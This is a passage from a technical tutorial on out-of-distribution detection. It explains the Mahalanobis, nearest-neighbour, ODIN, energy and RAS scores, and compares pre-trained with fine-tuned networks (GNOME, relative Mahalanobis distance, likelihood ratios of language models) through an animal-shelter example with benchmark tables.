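2. Average them within each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
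3. Subtract the class mean from each image's features and compute one covariance matrix Σ for all the classes together.
4. Score a new input by its distance from the nearest class: M(x) = max_c −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 1 and 0.01 within each class. An input that differs from the nearest class mean by 1 in the first feature scores −1. An input that differs by only 0.5 in the second scores −25, because familiar inputs hardly vary in that feature.

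The method assumes that each class forms a single normally distributed cluster and that all the clusters have the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify this by showing that such clusters lead to a softmax classifier. The converse does not hold, so the features of a network with a softmax layer may not form such clusters. The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate, as it is for the Fréchet distance.

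The nearest-neighbour score avoids both problems. One usually scales every feature vector to length 1, finds the k-th closest training image, and takes the negative of the distance to it:

s(x) = −‖u(x) − u_(k)‖, where u(x) = h(x)/‖h(x)‖

and u_(k) is the scaled feature vector of that training image. This requires no labels and assumes no particular shape. For example, if adult dogs form two separate clusters, one for large breeds and one for small, the class mean may lie in the empty space between them. An odd input there would get an excellent Mahalanobis score and a poor nearest-neighbour score. The disadvantages are that the shelter must keep the features of its training images, search them for every new photograph, and choose k.

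### ODIN

ODIN still uses the maximum softmax probability, but changes both the softmax and the input before computing it. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, define the score with a temperature T and a small step size ε:

1. Divide the logits by T and compute the top probability, S(x; T) = max_k exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).
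2. Find the gradient of log S(x; T) with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the top probability.
3. Move every pixel by ε in that direction: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log S(x; T)).
4. Run the network again on x̃ and accept the image if S(x̃; T) exceeds the threshold.

If the shelter accepts the image, it can classify the original version in the usual way, so ODIN does not change the network's answers.

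The temperature can change how a detector ranks two photographs. Suppose that, before any change to the pixels, their logits for puppy, adult dog and cat are as follows.

| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 6, 0, 0 | 9, 6, −6 |
| Top probability at T = 1 | 0.995 | 0.953 |
| Top probability at T = 1000 | 0.3347 | 0.3353 |
| Negative energy | 6.00 | 9.05 |

At T = 1, the top probability depends mostly on the closest competing class. Photograph B scores lower because its top logit is only 3 above the next. At a high temperature every competitor counts, because exp(−gap/T) is then close to 1 − gap/T. For N classes this gives

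S(x; T) ≈ 1 / (N − G/T),

where G is the sum of the gaps between the top logit and each of the others. G is 6 + 6 = 12 for photograph A and 3 + 15 = 18 for photograph B, so B now scores higher. The order reverses at a temperature of about 4.9. Beyond that, both probabilities approach 1/3 but their order stays the same. This agrees with the experiments of Liang and colleagues, in which raising T above about 100 made little further difference.

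The reversal helps only if familiar images have the larger total gap, and Liang and colleagues found that they usually do. Their network gave a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog a fairly high logit for "cat" but much lower ones for "car" and "truck". Unfamiliar images tended to have one high logit, with the rest nearly equal to each other, like photograph A. Some unfamiliar images will still have large total gaps.

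A temperature of 1,000 would be useless for calibration because it makes the predicted probabilities nearly equal. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that calibration uses much lower temperatures, and that in ODIN the temperature generally does more than the change to the pixels to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs.

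The pixel change, or nudge, adds information about how sensitive the network is to the image. To a first approximation,

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε · ‖∇_x log S(x; T)‖₁,

where the last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Suppose two images both have a total gap of 12, but the gradients of their total gaps have sums of 5,000 and 1,000. With ε = 0.0012, the nudge raises the total gaps to about 18 and 13.2, so the detector can now separate the images. Liang and colleagues observed that familiar images tend to have larger gradients, even in comparison with unfamiliar images that have the same score. If ε is too large, the approximation fails and detection gets worse.

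With T = 1000 and ε = 0.0012, ODIN cut the FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 network on cropped TinyImageNet images from 34.7% to 4.3%. A wider network improved less, from 38.9% to 23.4%. ODIN hardly helped when the new classes came from the same collection as the training classes. When Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes and tested it on the other 20, FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%. Detection was generally harder for datasets with a smaller maximum mean discrepancy from the training images.

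ODIN takes more computation than the softmax score because each input needs a backward pass for the gradient and a second forward pass. It also needs tuning. Liang and colleagues tried ten temperatures and 21 step sizes on 1,000 images held out from each OOD dataset, so they tuned the detector on the same kind of images they later tested it on. They report that the choice of tuning dataset seemed unimportant. Lee and colleagues object that OOD examples are often unavailable in advance, and *Generalized ODIN* (2020) searches for ε using only in-distribution data.

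The nudge is also designed for continuous inputs. A pixel's value can change by 0.0012, but a word like "cat" can't be changed by a tiny amount to give another word. One could instead nudge the vectors that represent words inside a language model, but the result may not correspond to any text. The method remains useful for images, and MetaSel, which predicts a fine-tuned network's errors, uses it.

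Lee and colleagues applied the same idea to the Mahalanobis score, nudging each input towards its nearest class, and also combined scores from several layers. With a CIFAR-10 network and images of house numbers as the OOD inputs, these additions improved detection more than the choice of distance did.

| Score | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 67.5 |
| Mahalanobis, last features only | 45.5 |
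| ODIN | 13.5 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 8.6 |
| Mahalanobis with nudge | 7.7 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers and nudge | 3.6 |

The plain Mahalanobis score was much worse than ODIN. A comparison that leaves out the small change to the input and the extra layers may therefore understate how well Lee and colleagues' full method works.

### When the network may still be right

Most of these experiments tested for semantic shift, where rejection is always correct. Under covariate shift, the network may still choose the right class, so rejecting a photograph can discard a correct answer.

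Many researchers therefore don't count covariate shift as something to detect. *COOkeD* (2025) treats inputs as in-distribution whenever their classes are known, because the classifier should be able to handle them. It also describes the common division of test data into "near-OOD" datasets, which differ from the training data only in their classes, and "far-OOD" datasets, which also have a substantial covariate shift and are therefore easier to detect. A detector may thus do well on far-OOD data partly by responding to a new style of image, which it should ignore under this definition.

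Tamang and colleagues want models both to classify known classes in new conditions and to reject new classes. They express this goal as minimising the sum of the risks on these two tasks, but reducing one risk can increase the other. In outlier exposure, the network trains on extra images from outside its task and learns to make low-confidence predictions on them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that outlier exposure improved detection for most semantic shifts but made a ResNet-18 generalise worse under covariate shift.

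### Rejecting the inputs that a given model gets wrong

Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose that the detector should accept every input that the model in use classifies correctly, whatever its distribution, and reject every input that the model gets wrong. It should reject all foxes, accept the infrared cats that M_T recognises, and reject those that M_T mistakes for dogs. It should also reject misclassified kennel photographs, although they are in-distribution.

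They tested this with ImageNet as the in-distribution data, eight datasets of new classes and four covariate shifts. The table shows why they think neither accepting nor rejecting all covariate-shifted images makes sense. Each cell gives the model's accuracy on the shifted images, followed by the share of those images accepted at the softmax-score threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images.

| Shifted images | ResNet-50 | CLIP, ResNet-50 | CLIP, ViT-L/14 |
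|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 72.4 / 93.9 | 59.5 / 95.4 | 75.8 / 94.6 |
| Sketches | 24.1 / 65.7 | 35.5 / 78.4 | 59.6 / 87.4 |
| Renditions (ImageNet-R) | 36.2 / 71.6 | 60.6 / 92.3 | 87.7 / 96.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0 / 81.5 | 22.8 / 89.5 | 70.7 / 91.2 |

The CLIP models were not fine-tuned on ImageNet, so calling its images "in-distribution" for them is a convention. CLIP ViT-L/14 classified 87.7% of the renditions correctly, and a detector that rejected all of them would discard those correct answers. ResNet-50 misclassified every image in ImageNet-A, yet a detector using the softmax score accepted 81.5% of them. ImageNet-A is a deliberately hard case because its images were selected from those that earlier networks confidently misclassified.

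Averly and Chao then compared five scores, including softmax, energy and the largest logit, on several networks. The softmax score was the best at separating correct from incorrect answers on ImageNet with every network, and generally the best on covariate-shifted images. For new classes, no score was consistently best. The softmax score did worse than other scores with the more accurate networks but did best with the CLIP version of ResNet-50.

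A small example suggests why the newer scores do worse at finding mistakes. If a photograph has logits of 12 for puppy, 12 for adult dog and −3 for cat, the network splits its probability almost evenly between the two dog classes, and its top probability is 0.5. But the negative energy is 12.7, higher than for either photograph in the ODIN example. The total gap is 15, which at a high temperature ranks this photograph above photograph A. Both scores correctly indicate that the picture looks like a dog, but neither reflects much of the uncertainty about which label is right.

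Errors were generally easier to detect in more accurate networks. One exception was a ResNet-50 trained with more data augmentation, label smoothing (which softens the training labels) and a longer schedule. It was more accurate than many of the other networks, but its wrong answers were harder to separate from its right ones.

On covariate-shifted images, the relation between accuracy and detection is partly a result of how detection is scored. Averly and Chao used the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted images that are correctly classified with the share of correctly classified images that the detector accepts. A detector that accepts everything has an F1 score of 2a/(1 + a), where a is the network's accuracy. Its score is therefore 0.39 at an accuracy of 24.1% and 0.93 at 87.7%, even though it can't detect errors. Comparisons between scores on the same network don't have this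 problem.

They also suggest setting the threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified ImageNet images rather than 95% of all ImageNet images. Misclassified images tend to have low scores, so this raises the threshold. With the higher threshold, every score rejected more images of new classes, and the softmax score improved the most.

Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, object that the proposal makes the detection task depend on the model. The inputs that should be rejected from the same dataset can differ between two networks, and the approach relies on having a robust network to begin with. For the shelter, every round of fine-tuning would change which photographs the detector should reject.

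Viviers and colleagues aim to detect the shift itself, for instance when a camera has developed a fault. Their method separates each image into a blurred version and the remaining fine detail, and trains a normalising flow, a network that computes probability densities, to learn which details normally go with which blurred images. It uses no classifier. They report that it accurately detects corrupted copies of images from CIFAR-10 and from a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

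The objection is strong if the aim is to monitor the camera, because the sensor can be faulty even if M_T still recognises the cats. It is weaker if the aim is to decide whether to use M_T's answer. That decision should depend on M_T, and a noise detector would reject many photographs that M_T classifies correctly.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

No score is best for every network, even when the task is only to detect new classes. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared several ways of editing a network's last features before computing the energy score. They used OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for OOD detection, and added networks it did not include. The table gives AUROC followed by FPR95 for three ImageNet classifiers.

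| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | 84.0 / 50.5 | 59.4 / 93.3 | 72.4 / 88.5 |
| ReAct | 87.2 / 42.5 | 80.9 / 64.1 | 79.1 / 66.2 |
| ASH-S | 89.7 / 35.1 | 26.9 / 99.7 | 22.7 / 98.7 |
| SCALE | 90.4 / 34.0 | 65.2 / 76.5 | 68.6 / 89.5 |
| RAS | 86.6 / 40.9 | 84.9 / 45.3 | 81.5 / 55.2 |

ReAct caps unusually large feature values. SCALE multiplies all the features by exp(r), where r is the sum of the features divided by the sum of the largest ones. ASH-S uses the same factor but sets the smaller features to zero. Guglielmo and Masana's RAS replaces the largest feature value with the average largest value in the training data, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on.

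SCALE and ASH-S do well on ResNet-50. Its last features are never negative, so r is at least 1. The features of ConvNeXt and ViT can be negative. If they are 4, 2 and −5 and the method counts only the 4 as large, r is 1/4 and no longer has its intended meaning. An AUROC of 22.7% means that ASH-S usually gives unfamiliar images the higher scores, which is much worse than guessing.

In the full comparison, RAS had the lowest FPR95 in seven of the eight dataset-network combinations and the highest AUROC in five. RAS has no settings to tune, whereas the other editing methods had the advantage of settings tuned on OOD data. It also barely changed classification accuracy.

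The Mahalanobis score seems to degrade less than the energy score on newer architectures. Guglielmo and Masana report that its average FPR95 on ConvNeXt-B was 33.6%, and 22.1% after applying RAS to the features. They used different trained copies of the networks for that test, so these figures are not strictly comparable with the energy results. On ordinary CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, the plain Mahalanobis score had FPR95s of 69.5% and 79.5%, respectively.

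Simple scores are still used for specialised images. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on plant diseases, describes the energy score as a retraining-free improvement on the softmax score.

Tests on covariate shift are newer and differ on what counts as the right answer. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested how well the OpenOOD methods detect covariate shifts, using the settings already tuned on new classes. To its authors' knowledge, this was the first comprehensive test of its kind. Images altered by adversarial attacks or produced by generative models were among the hardest to detect.

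*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) likewise counts a detector as successful when it separates ImageNet from corrupted photographs or from the renditions in ImageNet-R. Its seven baselines include the energy, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores, but neither ODIN nor the softmax score that did best in Averly and Chao's tests on covariate shift.

The same rejections would be errors by the definition in *COOkeD*. Averly and Chao would count each rejection as right if the network misclassified the image and wrong if it classified the image correctly. To get a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-R, a detector would have to score every rendition below every ImageNet photograph, including the renditions that CLIP ViT-L/14 classifies correctly. The shelter therefore needs to check whether a benchmark counts rejecting a correctly classified cat as correct before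 using it to pick a detector.

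## Whether the pre-trained or the fine-tuned network detects better

The shelter also has to decide which network should compute the OOD score. It needs M_T to classify photographs, but it can still compute a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score from the features of M_S. With either network, the score compares a new photograph with the kennel photographs, so D_T defines what is familiar. The features of M_S reflect whatever helped in pre-training, which may include a picture's setting and style, whereas fine-tuning regroups the features by class. A score from M_S therefore mostly measures whether a picture resembles kennel photographs in general, while a score from M_T mostly measures whether it resembles a typical puppy, adult dog or cat.

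### New domains and new topics

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, compared pre-trained and fine-tuned networks on text. They computed distance scores from the language model RoBERTa before fine-tuning and after ten passes through the target data. They fine-tuned it in three ways: with the usual classification loss, with the same loss after extra pre-training on the target texts, and with a contrastive loss that pulls texts of the same class together. They also included an earlier detector by Zhou and colleagues, with its own contrastive loss. The table gives the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score, where lower is better and random guessing gives 95%.

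| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Pre-trained (%) | Best fine-tuned version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | RTE, pairs of sentences for testing inference | 0.0 | 24.8 |
| Newsgroup posts | News items | 0.0 | 21.9 |
| Newsgroup posts | IMDB film reviews | 1.2 | 14.4 |
| IMDB film reviews | SST-2, single sentences about films | 0.4 | 61.8 |
| News items on some topics | News items on other topics | 93.9 | 46.7 |

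The pre-trained network detected other domains almost perfectly but did little better than guessing when only the topics were new. Fine-tuning made detection worse in the first four rows and much better in the last.

The fourth row is the closest to covariate shift, because both datasets have the labels "favourable" and "unfavourable". Uppaal and colleagues want the detector to reject every SST-2 sentence, even if the fine-tuned network classifies it correctly. Averly and Chao want a detector to accept whatever the network gets right, so many of those rejections could be errors by their definition.

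The result in the last row also depends on the score. The pre-trained network's AUROC on new topics was 81.6% with the nearest-neighbour score and 55.0% with the Mahalanobis score. The network's features therefore contain information about topic that the Mahalanobis score does not capture.

### From one cluster to many

Uppaal and colleagues measured the angles between feature vectors to explain the reversal. In the pre-trained network, the centres of two newsgroup topics were on average 1.5 degrees apart, while a typical post lay 4.3 degrees from the centre of its own topic. The topics therefore overlapped in a single cluster, and texts from other domains formed separate clusters. After one pass of ordinary fine-tuning, the topic centres were 91 degrees apart, and a typical post lay 20 degrees from the centre of its own topic.

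M_S might put all the shelter's kennel photographs in one cluster. A photograph of a fox behind the same bars would fall inside that cluster, while one of a puppy on a sunny lawn would fall outside it. M_T forms three clusters, so the fox may land between them, while the puppy on the lawn may land among the other puppies. A detector using the distance score from M_T would then accept the lawn photograph, which is the right decision if M_T also classifies it correctly.

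But fine-tuning can also put texts from another domain near the class clusters, even when they fit no class. More fine-tuning made this worse. With newsgroup posts as the familiar texts and RTE as the unfamiliar ones, the AUROC of the version with extra pre-training fell from 95.5% after one pass to 91.9% after ten. Stopping early is a possible compromise. Linear probing keeps the pre-trained features, but it reached only 61% accuracy on the newsgroup topics after 100 passes, compared with 86% for full fine-tuning after ten.

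Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, tested what kind of information disappears. As they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, they repeatedly checked whether a simple classifier could use its features to predict a sentence's length and to identify sentences in which two neighbouring words had been swapped. Accuracy on both tasks fell during fine-tuning, as did the ability to detect IMDB reviews as out-of-distribution.

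This also suggests that some of the near-perfect results come from easy tests. IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 sentences 19, so a detector could separate them by length alone. On two collections of online comments for detecting toxic language, the pre-trained network's FPR95 was 44% with one collection as the in-distribution data and 74% with the other.

Studies of images report a similar loss. A classifier with C classes needs at most C − 1 directions in feature space to tell them apart, so two are enough for the shelter's three classes. Yang (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, reports that fine-tuning on a single domain reduces the number of directions in which the features vary appreciably, and that FPR95 tends to rise as that number falls. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) found the same contrast as in text. Without fine-tuning, a nearest-neighbour detector had an FPR95 of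 0.9% on images from other domains but 79.7% on new classes from the same domain. After fine-tuning, a ResNet's FPR95 on other domains was 38.9%.

### Averaging the two distances

The shelter usually won't know in advance whether the next unfamiliar photograph will show a fox or come from a new camera. GNOME, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, therefore uses both networks. Let d_S(x) and d_T(x) be the Mahalanobis distances of an input from its nearest class in the features of M_S and M_T. The scales of the two distances differ, so GNOME standardises each with its mean μ and standard deviation σ on held-out target data before averaging:

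s(x) = −½ [ (d_S(x) − μ_S)/σ_S + (d_T(x) − μ_T)/σ_T ].

Suppose the fox is four standard deviations from the mean in M_T and average in M_S, while the lawn photograph is the reverse. Averaging the two distances gives 2 for each photograph. If the distances vary independently on kennel photographs, their average has a standard deviation of 0.71, so each unfamiliar photograph is 2.8 standard deviations from the mean. This is less than the 4 from the better network alone, but the other network alone would miss the photograph.

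Chen and colleagues tested RoBERTa on four pairs of datasets with the same classes but different kinds of text, and on four datasets with new classes. The table gives average FPR95.

| Mahalanobis detector | Same classes, different text (%) | New classes (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained features | 29.9 | 70.7 | 50.3 |
| Fine-tuned features | 81.0 | 33.9 | 57.4 |
| Fine-tuned after linear probing | 60.3 | 41.6 | 50.9 |
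| GNOME | 36.9 | 36.1 | 36.5 |

GNOME did slightly worse than the better network on each kind of shift but had the best average when both kinds were weighted equally. The fine-tuned features had an FPR95 2 points lower than GNOME's on new classes but 44 points higher on different kinds of text. On these figures, the fine-tuned features alone would do better than GNOME only if more than about 95% of the unfamiliar texts belonged to new classes. Kumar and colleagues proposed linear probing before full fine-tuning as a remedy for feature distortion, but it kept only part of the information about the kind of text.

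GNOME runs two networks on every input, so Chen and colleagues also compared it with an ensemble that averages the scores of several fine-tuned networks. Even with five networks, the ensemble's average FPR95 was 55.4%, so GNOME's gain comes from the different information in M_S, not merely from averaging. Using the larger of the two standardised distances worked slightly less well than averaging them. Replacing M_S with RoBERTa-large, which has about three times as many weights, raised GNOME's average FPR95 to 44.9%.

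### Subtracting a background

Another method tries to remove whatever all the familiar classes have in common. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, fit one normal distribution to each class, as usual, and a further one to all the target examples together. The relative Mahalanobis distance is the difference between the two distances:

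RMD_k(x) = MD_k(x) − MD_0(x).

Here MD_k is the squared distance from class k, and MD_0 is the squared distance from the background, which has its own mean and covariance. The OOD score is −min_k RMD_k(x). The class and background fits both use target data and features from the same network, so the "background" is not the source distribution. The method works with either M_S or M_T.

Suppose a network has 100 independent features, each with variance 1 and the same distribution in every class. Together they add about 100 to the squared distance of a familiar input, with a standard deviation of 14. One more feature separates two equally common classes, whose means are −5 and 5, with variance 1 within each. For a fox at 0, this feature adds 25 to the squared distance from either class, which is less than twice that standard deviation. The background has variance 26 in this feature and the same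 distribution as the classes in the other 100. Subtracting MD_0 therefore cancels those 100 features and leaves 25 for the fox, compared with an average of 0 for familiar inputs.

The subtraction would also cancel some covariate shifts. If a new camera moves one of the shared features by 10, it adds about 100 to both distances and nothing to their difference. The relative distance is therefore better suited to detecting new classes, such as foxes, than covariate shifts, such as a new camera, and Ren and colleagues tested it mainly on new classes. The table gives AUROC for the ordinary distance, then for the relative one.

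| Task and network | Pre-trained (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, ViT-B/16 | 67.2 / 79.9 | 94.4 / 93.1 |
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | 84.9 / 89.7 | 99.9 / 98.8 |
| New kinds of user request (CLINC), BERT | 75.5 / 92.0 | 97.9 / 97.6 |
| New classes in genomic sequences, BERT | 48.5 / 60.4 | 55.9 / 72.0 |

The relative distance helped the pre-trained networks most, which suggests that shared features had obscured useful information about the classes. After fine-tuning, the relative distance made little difference except on the genomic sequences. There, the ordinary distance reached an AUROC of 77.5% early in fine-tuning and then got worse, so its performance depended a good deal on when training stopped.

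### The ratio of two language models

Language models allow a more direct comparison because they assign a probability to every text. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, score a text by

S(x) = p_S(x) / p_T(x),

where p_S and p_T are its probabilities under M_S and M_T. A high value indicates an unfamiliar text. The inverse of this ratio is an estimate of the importance weight used to correct for covariate shift.

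By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best possible test for OOD texts is the ratio of their density to that of the familiar texts. Nobody knows the distribution of OOD texts, so Zhang and colleagues use M_S in its place, assuming that OOD texts are still ordinary human language.

Probability alone can fail badly because long texts have low probabilities. For example, a 200-token target text with an average log-probability of −2.1 per token totals −420, while a 20-token text from elsewhere, at −3.4 per token, totals −68, so the target text gets the lower probability. The ratio largely avoids this because both models score the same text. The table gives AUROC for Llama-2 7B, fine-tuned on the familiar texts without class labels.

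| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Probability alone (%) | Ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | SST-2 sentences | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Some kinds of user request (SNIPS) | Other kinds | 91.2 | 99.3 |
| Some kinds of user request (CLINC150) | Other kinds | 82.1 | 91.7 |
| Ordinary email (Enron) | Spam | 72.1 | 99.1 |
| Ordinary text messages | Spam | 96.0 | 86.6 |

The ratio did well on both new topics and new domains. But on CLINC150, a Mahalanobis detector that used the class labels reached 98.2%, so labels still help when there are many similar classes.

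Text messages were an exception. Zhang and colleagues point out that spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters, so the assumption of ordinary language fails. Even with a larger model, Llama-2 13B, the ratio's AUROC on text messages was only 81.0%. When they replaced M_S with a model fine-tuned on examples of spam, the AUROC rose to nearly 100%.

Short questions are also difficult. For MetaMath, a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio computed on the question alone had an AUROC of 21% for separating mathematical questions from general ones in the SQuAD collection. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the fine-tuned model answer first, since it tends to give strange answers to questions outside its field. The AUROC rose to 64% with the ratio for the answer alone and to 74% with the ratio for the answer given the question. For a legal model, however, these two ratios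 had AUROCs of 91% and 39% on SQuAD. The answer alone is the safer choice, but its AUROC of 64% for MetaMath is still poor.

### Three texts and two numbers

To see why misspelt spam causes trouble, suppose a shop has fine-tuned a language model on product reviews. The log-probabilities below are averages per token, so length does not affect them. The difference is log p_T − log p_S, which is high for familiar text, unlike S(x), which is high for unfamiliar text.

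| Text | Under M_T | Under M_S | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product review, from the target domain | −2.1 | −3.0 | +0.9 |
| A recipe, from elsewhere in the source data | −3.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Gibberish | −7.0 | −6.9 | −0.1 |

Fine-tuning made the review more probable and the recipe less probable. It hardly changed the probability of the gibberish, which is very low under both models. The gibberish therefore looks more like a review than the recipe does when judged only by the difference in log-probability between the models. A readable letter of complaint with log-probabilities of −3.0 and −2.9 would have the same difference as the gibberish, so no threshold on the difference could separate the two.

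The log-probability under M_T puts the three texts in the right order, but it is not enough either. A genuine review full of unusual brand names might have a log-probability of −3.6 under M_T and −4.5 under M_S. It would then look less familiar than the recipe under M_T alone, but the difference of +0.9 (M_T minus M_S) correctly suggests a review.

The shop can classify all of these texts by using both numbers. It could first set aside any text below −5 under M_S as unlike both the source and the target data, then use the difference to sort the rest. It would have to choose the first threshold carefully, since rare but legitimate texts also have low probabilities. The rule would also miss repetitive gibberish, such as one word typed a hundred times, because both models soon assign high probability to each further repetition.

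### Image detectors without fine-tuning

*Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi, 2024) introduces OODDB, an image benchmark for testing whether fine-tuning is worth the effort. In its first part, the familiar and new classes come from the same dataset of textures, aerial images, scenes, car models or everyday objects. In the second, the style changes too. For example, the detector might be given photographs of the familiar classes and then have to separate sketches of those classes from sketches of new ones.

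A detector should therefore accept a familiar object in a new style, whereas Uppaal and colleagues wanted theirs to reject familiar kinds of opinion in a new kind of text. The table gives AUROC for nearest-neighbour detectors that use features from DINOv2, a large network pre-trained without labels. The last column uses WiSE-FT, which here averages the weights of M_S and M_T equally to form one network.

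| Test | Not fine-tuned (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Weights averaged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes, same style | 79.8 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| New classes, new style | 71.3 | 74.8 | 78.6 |

In the second row, the familiar examples came from five styles and the test images from a sixth. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC there but slightly worsened FPR95, from 80.8% to 83.2%. It moved the typical scores of familiar and new classes further apart, but some familiar images scored so low that accepting 95% of familiar images required a lower threshold. Weight averaging helped the larger networks but made two smaller ones, pre-trained only on ordinary ImageNet, perform considerably worse than fine-tuning alone did.

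The best result under a change of style, 81.7%, came from CLIP without fine-tuning. CLIP compares each image with the names of the familiar classes, so the style of the example images cannot affect it. It did less well on textures, aerial images and car models, whose names are less informative to CLIP.

When ImageNet was the familiar dataset and the unfamiliar images came from quite different collections, fine-tuning no longer helped. Without fine-tuning, DINOv2 had an average AUROC of 92.5% and an FPR95 of 31.6%, while the best results after fine-tuning were 90.4% and 41.6%. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also found that DINOv2 detects unfamiliar images well without fine-tuning and that simple fine-tuning makes it worse. The results for new classes in the same style show that this does not hold for every task.

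Newer networks may reduce the need for fine-tuning even there. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, reached an AUROC of 94.3% on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 with frozen features from DINOv3 and no class labels. Ren and colleagues' ViT-B/16 reached about the same AUROC with fine-tuning, but at most 79.9% without it. The two studies prepared their images differently, so the comparison is approximate.

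Barkley and colleagues used a detector called ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the features and computes

T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / (−tr ∇s(z)), where s(z) = ∇ log p(z).

T compares the steepness of the log density at z with its curvature. For a standard normal distribution with d features, T is ‖z‖²/d, which is close to 1 for nearly all inputs when d is large. A vector at twice the usual distance from the centre has T = 4, and one at the centre has T = 0. ReSCOPED would flag both, although the density is highest at the centre. On the largest DINOv3 and Qwen3 models, a Mahalanobis distance from a single overall mean did about as well as ReSCOPED, so the choice of score mattered less than it did with older networks.

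The length of the feature vectors can also distort a comparison between M_S and M_T. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced much of the Mahalanobis score's uneven performance across 44 image models to variation in that length. Scaling every vector to length 1 consistently improved the results. The shelter should scale both networks' vectors this way before concluding that one has better features.

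### Undisclosed source data

Scores from M_S do not require the source data, but they are hard to interpret without knowing what those data contained, because the supposedly unfamiliar test images may have been among them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* describes such a case. The best networks had trained on ImageNet-21K, which included the images used as OOD data, before fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet, and they detected those images well. The images were unlikely under D_T but not under D_S, so the result may not carry over to objects that are new to both networks.

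The likelihood ratio has the opposite problem if the source data already contained many target texts. M_S might then give the product review −2.2 per token instead of −3.0, which would reduce the difference from +0.9 to +0.1. The shop could see that the ratio had become less useful, but not whether M_S had memorised those reviews or had been trained on many similar ones. A low probability under M_S also doesn't prove that a text was absent from the source data, since a model can learn rare material badly.

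One partial check is to test the detector on material created after pre-training ended. Photographs the shelter takes after M_S is released cannot have been in the source data, though very similar ones may have been.

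## Predicting a fine-tuned network's errors without labels

An OOD score from M_S or M_T measures how unusual a photograph is, but the shelter mostly wants to know whether M_T has classified it correctly. Suppose the shelter has 10,000 unlabelled kennel photographs and enough staff time to check 100 of them. *MetaSel* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2025) trains a small additional network on the outputs of both M_S and M_T to estimate the probability that M_T misclassifies each photograph. Staff then check the 100 photographs with the highest estimates.

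### Where the two networks disagree

MetaSel assumes that fine-tuning changes a network's predictions mainly where it moves the boundary between classes. Inputs near a moved boundary are harder to classify, so a difference between the outputs of the original network, M_S, and the fine-tuned network, M_T, suggests a possible error.

Suppose M_S classifies 70% of the kennel photographs correctly and M_T 90%. Their answers might overlap as follows.

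| | Share of photographs | Share that M_T gets wrong | M_T's error rate in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 68% | 2% | 3% |
| Different answers | 32% | 8% | 25% |

M_T's error rate is about eight times as high where the networks disagree. But M_T is still right in three-quarters of those cases, because the purpose of fine-tuning is to replace wrong answers with right ones. Comparing the answers also misses the 2% of photographs on which both networks make the same mistake. MetaSel therefore uses more information about each image:

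- the logits of M_S and the logits of M_T
- the difference between the two sets of logits, class by class
- whether the two networks choose the same class
- an ODIN score from each network.

For the shelter's three classes, this comes to 12 numbers per photograph. A network with one convolutional layer and two or three fully connected layers turns them into a probability of error.

The logits can show that M_S and M_T differ even when their answers match. If M_S gives logits of 2.1, 2.0 and −1 for puppy, adult dog and cat, and M_T gives 9, 1 and −2, both answer "puppy", but M_S scores "adult dog" almost as high. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues also tried adding image features from a separate pre-trained network, but this did not help. They suggest that the logits already contain the relevant information about the image.

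Subtracting the logits makes sense only if both networks have the same classes. A network pre-trained on ImageNet has a logit for "teapot" but none for "fracture", so the hospital could not use MetaSel without modification. The hospital could perhaps train a linear probe on the features of M_S and use the probe's logits instead, but the MetaSel experiments did not include such a case.

### Near or far from each training distribution

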